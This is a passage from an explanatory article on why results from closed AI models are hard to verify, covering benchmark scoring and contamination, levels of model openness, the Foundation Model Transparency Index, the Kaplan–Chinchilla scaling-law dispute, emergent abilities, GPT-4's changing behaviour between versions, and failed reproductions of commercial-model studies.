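# Reproducibility and Measurement in Large-Scale AI Research: Why Results from Closed Models Are Hard to Verify

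## Benchmark scores and what it takes to check them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Benchmarks have steered funding and interest in AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held its first benchmark for turning speech into text. The most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat plain statistical methods, and interest and funding declined. Both recovered after a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of sorting images into categories.

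A handful of companies own today's strongest language models, run them on computers they control, and sell access to them. Outsiders know what these models can do largely from scores that the companies measure and publish themselves. Each score is the result of an experiment, and another laboratory can check it only with access to the apparatus and procedure used.

### From training to a score

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers usually train a model in two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model's loss measures how far off its predictions are on average.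 In reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards outputs that meet some goal. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, writes in the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage is the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants.

A benchmark needs tasks, a grader that decides whether each output is correct, and a metric that turns those decisions into one number. The grader can be an answer key, a test program, a person or a second model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes examples of the first three. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on multiple-choice questions graded with an answer key. It scored 67.0% on HumanEval, where a test program runs the model's code to check whether it works. Human raters compared replies from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 without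 knowing which model wrote which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of about 5,200 prompts.

Developers try to test a model on material they kept out of its training. Training fits the weights to the training text, so a good result on that text may reflect only memorization. Developers usually split the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing prompts and settings, and a held-out test set that they use only for the final measurement. OpenAI followed this pattern with the school and professional exams it gave GPT-4, designing the procedure on one group of exams and reporting scores on another.

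Test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident. OpenAI checked for this and found parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench in GPT-4's training text, so it dropped BIG-bench from the results. The public knows this because OpenAI disclosed it. Anyone without the training data would have had a hard time finding out.

GPT-4's score of 86.4% comes from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. A question in this style might be "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. OpenAI used a "five-shot" prompt, in which the test software places five questions with their correct answers before the new question as examples. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software reads off a letter. The grader records a 1 if the letter is B and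 a 0 otherwise. The reported score is accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on the same test, and random guessing would score about 25%.

OpenAI measured the 86.4% MMLU score on the base model, which had only been through pretraining, while its customers got the model after the second stage of training. The difference in scores was probably small, since OpenAI reported that the two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exam questions. Still, a customer who ran all of MMLU on the product would have been testing a different model from the one in the published table.

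### Reproduction and replication

Reproducing a study means repeating it with the same model, data and procedure to see whether the same result appears, as when someone reruns GPT-4 on MMLU with OpenAI's prompts. Replicating it means testing the same claim with a new model, new data or a new procedure, for example by writing new questions in MMLU's 57 subjects to see whether GPT-4 does as well on them. If the rerun gives a different result, either the first measurement was wrong or some part of the set-up went unrecorded. If the score on the new questions is much lower, the original score may still be accurate, but only for the original questions.

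Researchers do not all use the two words this way, and some draw further distinctions. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) separates getting the same performance again from being able to make the same research claim again, because a claim is usually qualitative and can still hold when a score changes in the third digit. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a scale from studies that share only a written description to studies that share the full experiment. A second team with the full experiment can repeat the work closely, but a match shows only that this particular set-up gives this result. A team that has to rebuild everything from a description will match less often, but a match is then stronger evidence that the result does not depend on the original set-up.

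Replication is slow, and few people do it. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls it highly understudied and cites one effort in reinforcement learning where details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) and the scale of the rewards changed the apparent size of an improvement. An outside team could run those methods itself, but it may not be able to do the same with a model on a company's server.

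### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer has released. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, without access to its weights or training data. Anyone with the necessary hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Fully open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

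| Level | What an outsider has | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Text replies, through an app or a paid interface | Single outputs that prove themselves; the score of the service on the day of the test | Which part of the service produced the result; most probabilities; the training data |
| Open-weight | The weights and the code to run them | The score of a fixed model, on any day; full probabilities; the model's inner workings | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
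| Fully open | Data, training code and checkpoints as well | Overlap between test and training data; how an ability arose during training | A full rerun of the training, for those who cannot pay for it |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* by Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) gives the fullest argument that these levels matter. They point out that a closed model is often more than a language model. The service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a good arithmetic score may reflect the calculator rather than the model. The service also returns only text, which rules out some kinds of test. In one of their examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. To test the model's physical sense, a researcher would check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water",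 but the single most likely continuation does not provide those probabilities.

A closed model can also become unavailable. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Codex, a closed model for writing code. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) counts nearly a hundred academic papers that had relied on Codex and could no longer be reproduced.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluation and comparison, and they would let reviewers reject papers that use them without safeguards. This position is strict, since closed models include the strongest ones and hundreds of millions of people use them. Michaelov and colleagues make exceptions for research on how a product affects its users, which has to study the product itself, and for outputs that readers can check without trusting the model, such as mathematical proofs.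 One correct output of this kind shows that the system can do the task, but not how often it succeeds.

### From papers to product launches

Google's researchers published the language models BERT (2019) and T5 (2020) in peer-reviewed papers and released the code and weights. Within a few years, such models had become products, and developers were reporting results in company posts and system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks.

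The GPT-4 report of March 2023 marked a shift toward less disclosure. It has many pages of results but states that it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", or about how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Even a chart comparing GPT-4's final loss with OpenAI's prediction from much smaller models omits the amount of compute used. Its compute axis sets GPT-4's total at 1, so readers can see how accurate the prediction was but not how much compute went into the model. OpenAI did publish checks for leaked test questions, release software for running benchmarks, attach a long system card and promise to share more details with selected third parties.

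### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The December 2025 edition of this survey, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on inputs such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its testing, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The Index covers the companies' main models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4,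 which the companies have since superseded.

The Index's average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages for 2023 and 2024 were 37 and 58, so transparency appears to have dropped sharply in a single year.

The drop in the Foundation Model Transparency Index's mean score from 2024 to 2025 overstates the decline in transparency, because both the indicators and the companies changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the team deliberately made some harder. Four of the 13 companies were new to the Index, and all four scored below the average. Without them, the 2025 mean is about 49. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025),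 the team's own summary, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Companies were most secretive about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing its size, its make-up and outside access to it, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They averaged 26% on computing power. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 points overall, even though they released their models' weights.

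A few of the 100 indicators matter more than the total to anyone who wants to check a benchmark score. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Late in 2026, two of the largest developers published a little more about their models. OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed held-out dataset. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve, saying that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. According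 to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on social media at about the same time that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This new information is hard to check. OpenAI's held-out dataset comes from its private codebase, so outsiders cannot recompute any of the losses it published.

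### Why companies keep secrets

Competition is the most obvious reason for companies to withhold details of their models. A description of the data and the training method would save a rival much expensive trial and error. Even a loss curve reveals something useful to competitors. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits also discourage companies from naming their training data (Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion) and that publishing the results of risk tests could expose a company to liability.

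The other part of the case for withholding technical detail is that it may help someone build a dangerous system or steal one. Weights are a particular problem because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits for each kind of information, and allow for private reports to regulators alongside public documents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that laws and voluntary commitments already favour private disclosure, which cannot replace public information.

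These reasons are good ones for withholding a training recipe, which is a real trade secret, but weak ones for withholding the prompts and grading code for a public benchmark. Those reveal almost nothing about how a company built its model, yet ten of the twelve companies that published capability scores withheld them. Wan and colleagues take the spread from 14 to 95 as a sign that transparency is mostly a matter of each company's choice. That is probably right for prompts and code, but it is less convincing for data and compute. IBM, which put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, had less to lose by disclosing them, and the developers of the models that seem to have used the most computing power were also the most secretive about it.

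### The steps behind a published number

A benchmark score is the result of several steps, and an error at any of them can push it up or down. A company trains a model once, usually at a cost that rules out a second run. It serves the model from its own computers and may alter it there. A tester then chooses the prompts and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and repeated steps during a task. The grader marks the outputs, sometimes with a faulty answer key. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, which is called contamination. The company decides which results to announce. Because the test has a limited number of questions, the score also has a standard error, the typical distance between it and the score that endless repetition would give. Finally, someone interprets the score as a measure of an ability, which is fair only to the extent that the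 test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A leaked question raises a score, while a clumsy prompt or a wrong answer key can hide an ability the model has.

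## Training runs that outsiders cannot repeat

A frontier model, meaning one of the strongest of its time, usually comes from a single training run. Researchers can train a small model several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training text, and report how much the scores vary. Repeating a frontier model's run would cost as much as the original. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's laboratory DeepMind wrote in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that it is "typically only feasible to train these large models once". Without a second run, researchers cannot measure how much a frontier model's scores would vary.

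Developers also change several things at once between one model and the next. GPT-4 scored 16.4 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but outsiders cannot test an explanation such as scale because they have no pair of models that differ only in scale.

Full disclosure would not make a run exactly repeatable either. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a trained model, from the code and data to the type of processor and the timing of work across a cluster, and concludes that a rebuild might produce different weights even if the developer published every ingredient. Most scientific claims need only a second run with a similar result, not identical weights, but even that is expensive. The chip company AMD published everything about the small model described in *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), but repeated only the second stage of pretraining, using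 three seeds. That stage used 58 billion tokens, compared with 4.07 trillion in the first.

### Scaling laws

Since developers cannot experiment at full size, they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves as the model, the data or the computing power grows. They advised developers to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues later proposed this formula:

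L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

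Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and minimising the loss gives the condition aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The best model size therefore grows in proportion to C^m, where m = b/(a + b). If m is 0.5, model size and data should grow equally fast, and if m is higher, model size should grow faster than data.

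Kaplan and colleagues estimated m, the exponent relating optimal model size to training compute, at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it near 0.5. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's would have made each about 3.2 times larger. DeepMind tested the Hoffmann estimate by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The result was persuasive, but it compared only one training run of each model.

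### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers raise it gradually at the start of a run (warmup) and usually lower it later (decay). Kaplan's team had used one decay schedule for runs of every length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced a result close to Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which his team had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. Then they corrected the set-up step by step on two collections of web text.

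| Set-up | m on RefinedWeb | m on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching decay to the length of each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The warmup error shows how an honest mistake can distort a scaling law. Kaplan's warmup lasted so long that small models were still in it when they should already have stopped training, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. At small budgets, the best choice therefore seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of text, and the best model size seemed to rise steeply as budgets grew.

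*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a simpler account. Kaplan's team did not count embedding parameters, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Hoffmann's formula at Kaplan's model sizes, left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

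The two accounts overlap, since both involve uncounted parameters that matter mainly in small models. Porian and colleagues have better evidence on the number of causes, because they trained far more models and their counting correction closed only part of the gap. Their table does not establish how much each cause contributed, since the size of each step may depend on the order of the corrections. Researchers took about four years to find these errors, even though the original study's methods were public and its models took little compute to imitate.

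### Rebuilding the data from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size, and the third, fitting the whole formula at once, gave somewhat different results from the other two. They had not released the results of their individual runs, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered them from a scatter plot in the original paper. The file stored each dot as a drawing instruction, so they could read the model's size and compute from the dot's position, and the loss to within about 0.01 from its colour. They extracted 245 runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again.

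Their constants differed from the published ones. The published 80% interval for m ran from 0.454 to 0.455, while theirs was about 50 times wider. They estimated that an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of Hoffmann's co-authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. It also stopped early in each of the repeated fits meant to measure the uncertainty, so those fits barely moved from their starting point.

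Imprecise readings of the plot do not explain the wider interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used a program to extract 115 runs from another of the paper's figures at the precision stored in the file, and their interval was still more than 40 times as wide as the published one.

The two fits predict different losses for Chinchilla, which has N = 70 billion parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. Besiroglu's are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

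| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^a | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| B/D^b | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best model size for the same compute | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit supports that ratio, so fixing the mistake strengthened the paper's main conclusion. The published fit instead implies about 70 tokens per parameter, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, and this ratio rises slowly with the compute budget.

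The curve is also flat near its lowest point. Under Hoffmann's constants, shrinking Chinchilla from 70 billion to 41 billion parameters at the same compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.003. Small errors in the measured losses can therefore change the recommended size a lot, though a somewhat wrong size raises the loss only slightly.

### What depends on the fit

Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up under considerable checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes Chinchilla stated for all 50 models differed from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions, by up to 15.2%. The ratio was about 20 with either set of sizes. They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across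 compute budgets, while adding a fixed number to every size made the ratio drift as budgets grew. The second kind of error resembles Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters.

The most popular way of applying the rule has its own bias. Developers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided unless a equals b, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off even when the data contain no noise. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3. It recommended about 60% more tokens than a fit of the full formula did, and they estimated that this would waste 6.5% of the compute budget, or $1.4 million. Once they filtered out badly placed groups of runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

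Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for every version of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard fitting program had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75. Each data point also came from a single run with one seed, and the analysis did not account for random variation between runs.

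These factors look so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under Besiroglu's constants, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above the floor E, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. The difference in compute still matters because companies have to buy it. The evidence supports using scaling laws to divide a budget between model size and data, but gives much less support to extrapolating a single curve far beyond the largest run.

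### Emergent abilities

A smooth fall in loss does not imply a smooth rise in test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on sums with a few digits, and the score then jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, tests on small models give little warning of what a larger one will do.

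Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer is k tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the grader accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is p^k. For a ten-token answer, the scores are:

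| Accuracy per token (p) | Score on whole answers (p^10) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model seems to learn almost nothing as its per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.80, then seems to have a breakthrough as it rises from 0.80 to 0.99. On a test of 200 questions, the weakest model in the table would most likely score exactly zero. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a gradual improvement, revealing partial skill in the smaller models that the original scores had hidden.

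Wei answered in a blog post that for many tasks people care about the exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and p^k really does rise steeply. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it leaves open the possibility that a finer measure might have shown the rise coming. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues challenged the argument itself in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring rules. All-or-nothing scoring therefore cannot fully explain the results on those tasks. Another possible factor is that some models have practised a test's type of task during training.

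Relying on a single training run can also mislead. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly on artificial tasks. They found that performance climbed steadily with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, even though the chance of a successful run rose gradually. Anyone with one run per size would have seen only one of these patterns. A sharp jump in a published chart is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change in the model, at least until someone has tried a second scoring rule and a second seed.

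### Rival laboratories as a check

Although outsiders cannot repeat a closed model's training run, other laboratories keep reaching similar results with their own. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that its open-weight base model scored 87.1% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, slightly above GPT-4's 86.4% of the year before. DeepSeek had neither OpenAI's weights nor its training recipe. When a second team with different staff, code and hardware reaches the same level, it has replicated the result in an important sense, and the first score is unlikely to have been a fluke of one run.

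However, the teams are not fully independent. They read the same papers and train on much of the same web text, and some use one another's models. For instance, AMD's team used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model to help write part of Instella's mathematics training data. A flaw in a shared test would also mislead every team that used it.

Similar results from several laboratories are also weak evidence of what caused them. By 2022 several laboratories had followed Kaplan's advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and their developers trained each of them on roughly 300 billion tokens. The models' abilities were real, and readers could easily have taken the agreement among them as proof that size was the way to get those abilities. Chinchilla then outperformed all four with 70 billion parameters. The four teams had confirmed that such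 abilities were achievable, but they had all made the same mistake in balancing model size against training data.

To confirm a cause, a second team has to vary it on purpose. Other teams have done this for Hoffmann's rule that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's work on PaLM 2, which reached the same result, and DeepSeek's, which found a similar pattern that shifted with the quality of the text. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model as proof that an ability exists, but not as a basis for crediting that ability to a particular design or dataset. They add that even open weights may not be enough for that without the training data or code.

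### Fully open models as instruments

Outsiders can study training directly when a model is fully open. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for this purpose in 2023. It trained models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, so that models of different sizes differ in little else, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues later trained five of the small sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with nine more random seeds each, and published the results as *PolyPythias* (2025). Most runs followed a similar course, with a few outliers. This suggests that a single run is usually representative, though the evidence covers only models of those sizes.

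Checkpoints also let researchers watch an ability develop during training. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and two other open models on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models learned to copy text first and to do multi-step arithmetic much later, and they usually learned a combined task after its parts. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This similarity also depended on the choice of measure. It held when "learned" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when it meant reaching a set fraction of each model's own best score.

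The same paper lists nine models, which make 36 pairs, but reports correlations for 45 pairs, the number ten models would make. Anyone can investigate this small discrepancy because the checkpoints, tasks and code are public.

Size is the main limit on this kind of research. The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters, and Liu, Sun and colleagues followed it through its first trillion training tokens, which took about 8 × 10^22 operations. Meta used nearly 500 times as much compute for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Kaplan's exponent was wrong because of effects that were large in small models and faded in bigger ones. Experiments at 13 billion parameters cannot rule out a similar surprise in larger models.

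## Why the same hosted model gives different results

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so testing the same weights should give the same result next year as it does today. But customers can use a closed model only through a service, and the company that runs it can change the weights, the instructions given to the model or the hardware it runs on without telling anyone.

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with this arrangement. The versioning problem is that the model behind a name may change or disappear. The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the model or some other part of the service produced a result. The information restriction problem is that the service withholds things a test may need, such as the probabilities of different words. How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher wants to conclude:

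| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do the task | Enough | Enough |
| A solution that anyone can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| How well a model does on a test | Only if someone solves versioning | Enough |
| That one model does better than another | Only if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Enough |
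| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Only if someone solves all three problems | Enough |
| How a model works inside | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also take training data or code |

To solve the versioning problem, a company would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give some assurance that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this.

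### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known case of a changing model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side at the time. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the first result, that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

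The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test containing only primes cannot show whether a model can identify primes or just gives the same answer every time. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but neither version could really tell primes from composites.

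In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about what it would have by giving the same answer every time. But the March version's score suggests that it could tell primes from composites, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

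Much of the contradiction probably comes from the choice of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not identify them as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version may not have been doing much more than that. It correctly identified 16450 and 9175 as composite, but it wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder, although 3 × 1441 = 4323.

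GPT-4's behaviour did change between the two versions. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four. The June version also left out the steps on a harder task, counting the "happy" numbers in a range, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) When the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the working that made the March version accurate.

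This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour. They say a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, while the cheaper training afterwards can change how it behaves. They concede that this distinction does little to help a customer whose prompts have stopped working.

Other tasks in the study show that a change in format can easily be mistaken for a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4's score on a set of questions that it answered by searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version gave some correct answers in a layout that the search software could not read.

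A model's score can also stay fairly steady while many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on an American medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some variation is normal even without an update, so Chen and colleagues measured it for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Rerunning the March version changed 2.8% of the answers, and rerunning the June version changed 7.0%. Switching from March to June changed 27%.

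### Retired models and failed reproductions

Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that study, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support that Thursday for Codex, a programming model used in nearly a hundred papers. After complaints, it let researchers apply for continued access for a limited but unspecified time. OpenAI kept dated versions of its newer models available for only three months, often less time than a paper spends in peer review.

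When a model is no longer available, a failed reproduction is hard to interpret. If a researcher reruns an old experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, the original paper may have been wrong or the models may differ.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to reproduce published studies of language models in software engineering. They started with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five turned out to be usable. The team ran four of the five studies 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times, then checked whether the published numbers fell within the range containing 95% of their own results. They could not fully reproduce any of the studies. They partly reproduced two and failed with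 the other three. These are some of the results:

| Task | Measure | Published | 95% range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code | Successful translations | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating Go code | Successful translations | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarising Java code | Similarity to a human summary | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Summarising PHP code | Similarity to a human summary | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
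| Writing text-search patterns | Correct on the first try | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% |
| Finding security flaws | Share of alarms that were correct | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Sorting computer logs (Hadoop) | Edit-distance score | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 |

The cause of the largest gap, about 30 points in code translation, is unclear. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir's team had to pick a version. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. Either step could have lowered the scores.

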